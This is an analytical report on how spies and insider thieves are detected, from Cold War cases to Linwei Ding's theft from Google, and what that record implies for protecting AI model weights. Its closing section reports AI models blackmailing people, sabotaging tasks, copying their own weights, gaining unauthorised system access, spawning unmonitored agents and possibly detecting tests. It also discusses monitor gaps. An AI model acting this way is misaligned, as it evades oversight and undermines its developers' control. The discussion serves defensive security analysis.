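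The newspapers made her sound like a major atomic spy. MI5 assessed that her information, which concerned the metal casing of reactor fuel, saved the Soviet Union a few weeks at most. MI5 had an obvious interest in playing down a spy it had failed to pursue, but it gave a specific reason, that Soviet scientists had copied the American design and not the British one.

The notes also named John Symonds, a former London police officer, as the KGB agent SCOT. He had described his KGB work in the 1980s, but the police and the Director of Public Prosecutions thought he could not be taken seriously. He already had immunity from prosecution, granted during an inquiry into police corruption. The notes supported his claim to have been an agent but also showed that the KGB did not trust him.

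A junior civil servant codenamed HUNT is a less famous but better example of someone who had escaped notice. Norwood had reportedly recruited him in 1967. MI5 seems to have learned of him only from Mitrokhin's notes, after HUNT had died. The KGB had thought little of HUNT's information.

The prime minister told Parliament that the authenticity of Mitrokhin's material had been "proved beyond doubt" (Hansard, 2000). The Intelligence and Security Committee explains that officials first judged his reliability mainly by comparing his notes with cases they already knew. This is a sensible test, but it can't directly confirm each new name. The notes are also only a selection from the files, and they stop in 1984, so they contain nothing about anyone the KGB recruited after that.

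### East German agents in West Germany

East Germany may offer the best check, because its foreign intelligence service, the HV A, collapsed along with the state. The HV A had about 1,550 informants in West Germany in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of East German secret police records. *Über die Kunst, DDR-Spione zu enttarnen* (Müller-Enbergs, 2005) gives a total of about 6,000 spies there over the service's lifetime.

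The HV A therefore had more than seven times as many agents in West Germany in a single year as Herbig lists for the United States in almost seven decades. The comparison is weak evidence of how many American spies remain unknown, because the two Germanys shared a language and many families, and some informants may have been couriers without access to secrets. But it shows how large an espionage effort one service could sustain.

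The HV A destroyed most of its files, and only one in six of its more than 63,000 case files survives, according to Müller-Enbergs. Two other sets of records partly make up for the loss. One is Rosenholz, a set of copied index cards that the CIA obtained and partly returned to Germany in 2000. The other is SIRA, a database of information HV A staff received between 1969 and 1989.

A SIRA entry gives a source's alias and registration number. A researcher can look up that number in the card index and usually find a person, with an address, workplace and occupation. Together, the two sets of records show who someone was and what he or she delivered. A card alone proves much less, since about 300,000 survive, far more than the service had agents.

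The most important figure for survivorship bias is the number of the 1,550 agents that West German counterintelligence had identified before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. No reliable figure seems to be available. Calculating one would require matching the cards and SIRA entries against West Germany's 1989 lists of suspects. Later convictions can't be used instead, because the opened files helped to produce them.

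The loss of the case files also brings back some of the bias toward caught spies that the archive might have removed. The Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011) reports that researchers rely heavily on West German successes, interrogations, trials and defectors. Those sources describe agents who had already been exposed. SIRA is a better check because it recorded deliveries whether or not anyone caught the source.

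### Cases that never reached court

Norwood and Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos physicist, were among many spies who were identified but never prosecuted. Haynes and Klehr name six people identified through Venona who were prosecuted, and write that the rest lost their government jobs or otherwise ceased to be a threat. A fuller list would add a few more, such as Klaus Fuchs's courier Harry Gold, but those convicted would still be only a small share of the spies revealed in the telegrams.

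Counting only convictions understates the value of decrypted messages and foreign sources, because governments often refuse to reveal them in court. It gives too much weight to stings and searches, because they produce evidence that prosecutors can show a jury.

Herbig's database includes some people whom the government never prosecuted, but Taylor and Snow's includes only people officially charged with spying, so it leaves out William Weisband. That omission matters because, according to the NSA history, he did very grave damage to American codebreaking against the Soviet Union.

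Even Herbig's broader rule can't cover dismissals that stayed secret. She writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the government has not made public, and still more that nobody has uncovered. If an agency quietly dismissed a spy after a failed polygraph or a check of bank accounts, that success is missing from the record of those methods.

In Europe, a study limited to convictions would omit about a third of the 62 people in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's first study. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence researcher, told Science Norway that many countries' laws date from a time when a suspect almost had to be caught red-handed. Differences between countries in the number of convictions may therefore reflect their laws as much as the number of spies in each country.

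### Estimating the total from two lists

When two sources each name some of the spies, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total number. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark some fish, release them and check what share of the next catch is marked.

Imagine that a defector names 40 spies and that decrypted messages name 30, with 12 people on both lists. The defector knew 12 of the 30 people in the messages, or 40 per cent. If he also knew 40 per cent of all spies, his 40 names imply a total of 100:

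Estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different people, so about 42 spies remain unknown.

This works only if being on one list makes a spy no more or less likely to be on the other. Otherwise the estimate can be wrong, as the earlier example with 200 spies shows. Suppose each of two sources finds 10 per cent of the careful spies and 60 per cent of the careless ones. Each list then has 70 names. On average, one careful spy and 36 careless ones appear on both, an overlap of 37. The formula gives 70 × 70 ÷ 37, or about 132, although there are 200 spies. Careless spies are more likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

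The estimate can also be too high. If everyone on the first list goes to prison and the second list names only people who are still spying, the lists may barely overlap, which would make the estimate far too high.

Names are also hard to match correctly. Norwood was TINA in the telegrams and HOLA in Mitrokhin's notes, so a researcher who compared only cover names would count her as two people. If researchers missed three of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

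Venona and Mitrokhin's notes are a poor pair for this calculation. Both depend largely on KGB records, so an agent whom the KGB mentioned often was more likely to appear in both, and a spy who worked for China could not appear in either. At best, the method would estimate the number of KGB agents in the years that both sources cover, not the total number of Americans spying for foreign countries.

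### Was there another American spy in the 1980s?

Some former CIA officers believe that the losses of 1985 point to a spy who has never been caught. Milton Bearden, who later ran the CIA's Soviet division, made this argument in *The Main Enemy* (2003), written with the journalist James Risen. Robert Baer argued it at greater length in *The Fourth Man* (2022). The title refers to a suspected fourth spy, after Ames, Hanssen and Edward Howard, and nobody has been charged as that spy.

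The argument depends largely on timing. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, was recalled to Moscow in mid-May 1985 and interrogated. Ames did not hand over his long list of sources until 13 June. Hanssen did not write to the KGB until October, and Howard had left the CIA in 1983. If none of them betrayed Gordievsky before mid-May, someone else may have.

Unexplained losses have been a good reason to look for another spy, but they can be poor evidence of who it is. In 1988 the CIA had six losses that Howard's betrayal could not explain, and the spy responsible turned out to be Ames. The leak about Felix Bloch also pointed to another spy. It was Hanssen, but investigators first suspected Brian Kelley, who was innocent.

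The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ames had been in touch with the KGB since mid-April, so he could have given it Gordievsky's name earlier than he admitted or remembered. Or the KGB might have begun to suspect Gordievsky through its own inquiries.

A few unexplained losses do not have to mean there is another traitor, because an agency would lose some sources to surveillance or carelessness anyway. To take invented figures, if an agency ran 50 sources and each had a 4 per cent chance a year of being caught in these ways, it would lose two a year on average, and three or more in about one year in three.

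At least one American who spied in the 1980s has quite likely never been identified, given how many agents were never identified even in telegrams that codebreakers could read. It is much less certain that such a person caused these particular losses. A dated KGB record showing who first reported Gordievsky could settle the strongest part of the argument, but no such record is public.

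## Technology employees caught taking AI secrets

Among cases of employees taking AI secrets, Linwei Ding's has the fullest court record. Ding, a software engineer at Google, took the company's plans for the supercomputers on which it trains AI models. Nobody has proved that he worked for a foreign government, but Google had much the same means of catching him as a government agency has of catching a spy, including logs, entry badges, cameras and coworkers.

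### A year of copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centres run AI models efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he first uploaded confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Within a month, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, had offered him a job as its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding kept uploading files until the following May. He spent nearly five months of that time in China, where he met investors for Rongshu, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

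Prosecutors' count of the files rose as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentions more than 500 files, and the version filed 11 months later mentions more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives a final figure of 1,255 documents, or about 25 a week on average, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

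Google logged transfers out of its network, and software and human analysts checked its records for malicious activity. One alarm compared where an employee's badge had opened a door with where his account was connecting from. But Ding changed the format of the documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

### The alert, the pitch and the logs

The superseding indictment gives these dates:

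| Date | What happened | Days since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first files | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | He ends the main series of uploads | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China, and Google detects it within six days | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | He answers a Google investigator's questions and signs a statement | 566 |
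| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and searches his records | 587 |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing | 595 |

Google's monitoring therefore gave the first warning, and an investigator questioned Ding within six days of the upload. But the monitoring had detected only his latest upload. Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. In the signed statement, he declared that he had permanently deleted every copy.

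He still had the earlier files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

When Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as another company's chief executive, it cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which revealed the year of uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. On 8 December, Ding also assured the investigator that he had no plans to leave Google. The employee admitted that Ding had requested the scans, but only after Google had found the footage.

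Google already had the records it needed on 8 December, but the indictment mentions no search of them before 29 December. An earlier search might have exposed the theft before Ding copied the files to his own computer. But it would have shortened the 587 days by only three weeks, because 560 of them had passed before the upload that Google noticed.

Google detected the engineer's last upload, but news of his Beijing presentation prompted the search that found the rest. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is only partly right. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his scheme collapsed in the weeks after the presentation.

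The indictment does not explain how Google heard about it. Someone in the audience may have passed the news on. Or a colleague or investigator may have looked Ding up because he had resigned three days earlier. In that case, the scrutiny that companies give departing staff helped to catch him.

Ding was exposed partly because he needed investors. He told them he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, and a Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" about Google's system. If Ding had given the same files to a foreign intelligence service, which would have had no reason to advertise, Google might have had only the December alert, for which it had already accepted an innocent explanation.

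He does not seem to have been especially skilful. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That makes the 19-month delay more worrying, because a careful thief would probably have been harder to find.

### Convicted of theft, cleared of espionage

In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

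The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, but it dated from September 2023 or later, months after he finished the main series of uploads. At a hearing in June, prosecutors argued that his download in December was part of the same crime. Judge Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as theft. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

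On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

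Sentences for stealing technology vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served and released, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

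Ding belonged on a list of convicted spies in February 2026, but not after the August ruling. That ruling does not change how Google found him, because Google's logs recorded the files he copied and had no information about whom he meant to help.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings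 there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was installed, so footage of the accused employee nearby does not prove that he planted it. OpenAI told Tucker that it had used its own AI models to analyse the device and identify the employee responsible, and that it had evidence he planned to place more devices. OpenAI sells those models and has an interest in praising them, and its statement does not show how much they added to the camera footage and ordinary detective work.

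Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their claim that a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country in October. Prosecutors cited his Saudi ties to argue that he might flee. Those ties would not prove that any recording was meant for the Saudi government, and the charge against him doesn't require such proof.

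A judge at first ordered Alfozan held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He was later released on a $1 million bond. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked a judge to revoke the bond, while his lawyer says he has complied with every condition and will not flee.

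| Conduct | First lead | Delay after the first known act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's upload of 2 December 2023 | Google's monitoring | Six days at most | He signed a statement and kept his job |
| Ding's uploads from May 2022 | News of his presentation in Beijing, which led Google to search its logs | 587 days | Convicted of theft; one day less than a year in prison; appealing |
| Alfozan's alleged recorder | Staff found the device | About two days | Charged, not convicted |

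The difference between two days and 587 is poor evidence that companies have become better at catching insiders. A cleaner or technician can come across a recorder, but copying a file leaves the original in place. If OpenAI's staff found the recorder by luck, another one might have stayed hidden for months. The two days are also counted from the earliest act investigators have described, and the FBI was still investigating when OpenAI gave its account, so the actual interval may be longer.

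### Cases that companies settle themselves

A company has even more freedom than a government agency to keep its discovery of a spy secret. It can dismiss the employee, make him return the files and tell nobody. On 8 December 2023, Google questioned Ding and accepted his written promise. If he had then stayed in his job and never spoken in Beijing, the public might not have heard of the case.

Companies also have reasons to go public, such as recovering stolen material, stopping a rival from using it or deterring other employees from stealing. They are more likely to do so when they have strong evidence and the story does not make their security look too bad. Public cases may therefore make company monitoring look better than it is. A civil suit can add detail, but the company writes the complaint, and if the case settles, a court may never test its claims.

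Court papers can also overstate a company's security, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Ding's prosecutors therefore listed Google's guards, badges, cameras, training and monitoring, and stated that only employees who needed the secrets for their jobs could access them. His lawyers, who had the opposite incentive, argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also complained that Google labelled documents inconsistently and had marked a cartoon as confidential.

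The two sides may have been describing different documents, since only 105 of the 1,255 were alleged trade secrets. Their disagreement also matters for detection. If 160,000 people are allowed to open a document, opening it is hardly suspicious, and if harmless files carry the same label as valuable ones, an alarm based on labels will waste analysts' time. Google's precautions were legally sufficient, as the theft convictions show, but they failed to reveal the main series of uploads for 19 months.

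Departing employees are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because a resignation gives a company reason to check what someone has recently copied, as does a new job with a competitor. A company that reviewed only the records of people who left would catch only leavers this way, even if most thieves had kept their jobs. It would miss an engineer who kept working there while supplying a foreign government, although he could do more damage.

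### No known insider theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an employee at a leading AI company stealing the weights of one of its most advanced models. Ding took designs for chips, machines and software used to train and run models. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

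This is only slightly reassuring. Few people may have had both the access and the motive to steal weights, and companies may have stopped those who tried. But a company might also fail to notice a theft, or keep quiet about it. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, and three had occurred, there would be about an even chance that the public knew of none of them.

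## What the record implies for protecting model weights

According to RAND (2024), at least one and arguably two of the most capable AI models of their time have leaked irretrievably. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in 2024. Both companies had shared copies with outsiders, and nothing public suggests that either company's own employees leaked them. The companies learned of the leaks because anyone could download the files. A foreign intelligence service would run stolen weights on its own computers, where the developer couldn't see them being used, so the developer would need another way to detect the theft.

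### Which detection routes would work

| Route | Who controls it | Could it work before the weights leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sources and decrypted messages | Governments | Rarely |
| Unexplained money | Mostly governments | Rarely, since payment usually follows delivery |
| Reports by colleagues and relatives | The company and the FBI | Sometimes |
| Stings | The FBI | Yes, if the thief looks for a buyer before copying |
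| Decoys and access logs | The company | Yes, if someone reacts at once |

A company can't recruit sources inside a foreign intelligence service, so it depends on its government to pass on what such sources report. Officials may hesitate to warn the company, because a warning could expose the source. The warning may also be vague, since the source might know only that his service has a particular model. The company would then have to list everyone who could have copied that model. The CIA failed for years to make a comparable list after its losses of 1985. A company can prepare by keeping access records for a long time. After six months, the Air Force destroyed flight records that might have led investigators to Ana Montes.

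Aldrich Ames's house stood out because his colleagues knew roughly what a CIA officer earned. At a company whose engineers own valuable shares, a house without a mortgage would not stand out. A private employer also has no general right to see employees' bank records like the ones investigators compared with Ames's meetings.

A recruiter may not need to pay an engineer, which would leave no payment to find. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with a co-author of RAND's report. Nevo expects skilled recruiters to tell engineers stories that fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI should belong to everyone might hear that the weights will go to the public, and someone who fears rapid progress might hear that a leak would remove the companies' incentive to race. Recruiters may also start with a harmless favour, ask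 for more, and later threaten to reveal what the engineer has done. A company can weaken that threat by letting staff report their own small breaches without losing their jobs.

Nevo also says that colleagues usually suspect something, so it matters whether they report it. Spy cases only partly support this, because people remember suspicions more readily after an arrest. Someone who copies weights once may also give colleagues much less to notice than a spy who carries out papers for years. Colleagues would be most likely to notice the preparations, such as a request for access that the person's job doesn't require.

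Stings would miss an engineer who already works for a foreign service or who sells to a friend at a rival company, but companies can also set their own traps. Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, and plans it published with the October 2024 version included decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody's job requires opening a decoy, so an alarm on one should produce few false positives. But an engineer who works with the real files every day would know where they are and might never open a decoy.

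Logs are the most promising way to detect an insider if few people can access the weights. At the invented rate used earlier, 40 false alarms a day for 40,000 people, a group of 50 would produce one false alarm every 20 working days. With so few alarms, analysts could investigate each one properly while the person was still in the building.

### One copy is enough

Of the 48 Americans in Herbig's data who began spying between 1990 and 2015 and passed information, 34 spied for a year or more. For many kinds of secret, catching a spy late still helps. If a spy would have delivered equal amounts every month for five years, an arrest after one year prevents 80 per cent of the loss. But if someone hands over a set of model weights, arresting them a year later prevents none of the loss of that model.

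Most of the 34 spies took things that were easier to hide than a file of several terabytes, so their cases are not a forecast for AI companies. But even if detection took a twentieth of a year, that would be 18 days, which is ample time to move a file. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, says that in April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get access to an unreleased model. Although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, the model had been accessible for about two weeks. The contractors never got the weights, but if they had, containing the problem that quickly would have made no difference.

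Detection is therefore most useful before the copying ends. Spies often prepare for a long time. Brian Regan, for example, browsed files outside his duties for more than a year before he offered any. A thief may have to obtain access, find a way to get the weights out and test it, and each step gives the company a chance to stop him.

One objection is that stolen weights become outdated. New models appear every four months on average, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). A foreign laboratory that wanted to keep up would need someone to steal repeatedly, and he could be caught like any long-serving spy. Nevo accepts that the age of the weights matters for economic competition, although he thinks one theft could still give a country an advantage of years. Age matters much less if the model can help someone build a weapon, because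 the model remains just as dangerous after its developer has released a better model.

Detection also allows a response. Police may recover the file if the thief has not yet passed it on, and the company can close the route he used. Governments and software makers can prepare for what the model makes possible, for example by fixing security flaws it could find. But an AI company can't disable a stolen model, whereas the Navy could change its cipher keys after John Walker's arrest.

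The prospect of being caught may deter theft even when detection would come too late to save the weights. An engineer who expects to be identified from the logs within a month has good reason not to copy anything. Deterrence should work best on people who want to keep their jobs and stay in the country, and worst on someone who has already booked a flight out or whose relatives are being threatened by a foreign state. Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year is also a mild penalty compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a set of weights can be worth.

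These replies justify keeping good logs and investigating old losses, but not relying on detection after a theft, as intelligence agencies often had to. A company should put most of its effort into making the weights hard to copy in the first place.

### RAND's levels and the number of people with access

RAND sets out five security levels, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level is the first meant to stop insiders. RAND's recommendations include cutting the number of people who can access the weights, keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, running an insider-threat programme and hiring outside teams to attack the defences.

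RAND based the levels on expert judgment rather than on a record of thefts. Only two of the 32 people it interviewed were insider-threat specialists. Its case for restricting access is still strong, because most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weight file and can use software that runs the model without letting them copy it.

Nevo gives a simple calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that at least one of them leaks is almost two-thirds. The same assumption shows what happens when fewer people have access, and when no one can act alone:

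| People with access | Chance that at least one would leak | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

The last column matters if every request needs a second person's approval. Two willing thieves would still have to find each other without alerting anyone else. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is wrong if one recruiter approaches a whole team or one thief persuades a friend. A careless approver could also let a thief through. At Google, a colleague scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

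Nevo's 2 per cent probably greatly overestimates the share of employees who would steal. Herbig's figures imply that about one cleared American in three million starts spying in a given year, not counting undetected spies, although few cleared people have access to anything as valuable as frontier weights. Even if each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the risk from 50 people would be about 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent at Nevo's rate. Giving fewer people access lowers the risk at either rate, so a company can do it without knowing which is right.

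Testing can show how many theft attempts a company's monitoring misses, which court records don't. The company can secretly ask a few trusted employees to try to remove a harmless file the same size as the model weights. A tester from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to rud.is.

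RAND's 2026 sequel covers algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways these secrets can leak, including casual conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each researcher only the information they need. At the top two levels, companies might also have to work in isolated buildings and restrict researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help.

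The record of human spies applies better to algorithmic secrets than to weights. An engineer can carry a technique in his head, as Ronald Pelton did with what he knew about the NSA, and can keep passing on secrets for years. New techniques also keep appearing. Between 2012 and 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Catching a spy after a year would still protect later discoveries, so colleagues' reports, foreign sources and patient investigation are more useful for protecting these secrets than for protecting weights.

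### What Anthropic says about insiders

Anthropic's unusually specific public statements about insiders show how hard the problem is. The security standard for its strongest models originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic uses "sophisticated" for anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, whether or not they know anything about spying.

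Anthropic still has controls that would hinder an engineer who tried to steal weights. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, only approved devices can connect, and people with special privileges must prove their identity again every hour. The company also limits outbound data and searches central logs for unusual activity. It has withheld some details, so outsiders can't judge how easily an engineer could get around these controls.

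According to rud.is, the August 2026 report kept the exclusion and stated that no leading AI developer could reliably stop such insiders or the most capable states. The claim is plausible, since the CIA, FBI and NSA all failed to stop insiders despite guards, vetting and, in most cases, polygraphs. However, Anthropic has an interest in saying that its rivals are no better. The report also warns that weight theft will become more attractive as companies close off other ways to access their models.

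Anthropic recommends stronger protections for the whole industry than it has in place itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends guarding against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's fourth level. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that leaving state attackers out of scope is no longer acceptable, given how capable the company's internal models have become. That is a fair criticism of the pace, although stating the gap openly is more useful than promising protection the company can't deliver.

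Anthropic is trying to close some of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says that by October the company had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

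### Vetting AI staff

American AI companies generally can't screen employees with polygraphs, as the CIA does. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also forbids employers from making one a condition of employment.

The federal act has an exception for investigations of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have reasonable suspicion that he was involved. Even then, the employer needs other evidence to dismiss him over the polygraph chart or for refusing the test. The law allows the polygraph in roughly the situation where it is most informative, after a known loss and with a short list of suspects. If the law let companies test everyone, most positive results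 would be false.

The case for government clearances is stronger, despite vetting's poor record of exposing active spies. Officials can check intelligence files that no company can see, and they can share secret warnings with people who hold clearances. If a few of a company's security staff and executives were cleared, officials could tell them that a foreign service has one of the company's models or has recruited one of its engineers.

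Requiring clearances for every researcher near the weights would be far more disruptive. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, long enough for about two generations of models at Goldstein's rate. Normally only American citizens can get full clearances, so the requirement would exclude many of the foreign-born researchers who build these systems. Unless a law or government contract requires it, employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin or, for many permanent residents and refugees, their lack of citizenship.

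The government could impose such a requirement. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. If officials applied a rule like that to employees, a company might have to remove people who already knew its secrets. That can backfire, as it did when the CIA fired Edward Howard and he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

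Some states jail or threaten the relatives of people they want to recruit, as Nevo describes, so researchers with family in those countries face a danger that their colleagues don't. Supporters of stricter vetting can cite this danger, but it is a better argument for offering these researchers confidential help than for excluding them, because a researcher who expects to lose his job over a threat will hide it. Nationality is also a crude guide. British officials investigated both Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls partly because they were German refugees, and only Fuchs was a spy.

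Companies can avoid much of this dispute by applying the strictest checks only to the few people who can copy the weights. The smaller that group is, the less a clearance requirement would cost and the less the company would depend on clearances.

### AI systems as insiders

An AI system may itself have trusted access to secrets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat AI models in sensitive jobs as possible insider threats. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model running on a classified network.

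In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour in artificial tests does not show what models will do at work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, given internet access by a configuration error, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to thezvi, Anthropic found the incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

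The proposal is that agencies should test each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and add controls that limit the damage if it evades the tests and the monitoring. Several of the best ways of finding human spies have no equivalent for models, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. A model has no bank account or travel record to check and no former wife to report it, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

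The lessons about access and logs do apply to model weights. In one case described by rud.is, an Anthropic employee's AI agent started other agents without the usual permission checks or monitoring, on computers holding very sensitive resources. One of those agents deleted many other jobs. People noticed the deletions, but Anthropic could not confirm that they were a mistake because it had no record to check. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have gone missing, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

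Partial monitoring leaves a similar gap. Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.2 per cent of the traffic in which the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating occurred, according to rud.is. If an incident involved 100 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of sampling at least one. Responses also have to be faster for AI models than for human insiders. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, while Anthropic's system blocks suspicious actions as they happen.

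Passing a safety test should count for no more than the polygraphs Ames passed, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested. In other ways, models are easier to test than people. Staff can stage the same temptation thousands of times, vary the details, and stop a suspect model without ruining an innocent person's career. The monitors need checking too. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and followed the FBI's inquiries on its own computers, and an AI that reads every log at a company would see even more.

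Copies of a model also have the same weights, so they may share a hidden fault. A rule that two employees must approve a request provides some protection because they are different people, but it would provide much less if the approvers were two copies of one model. The second approval should therefore come from a human or from a model with a different origin.
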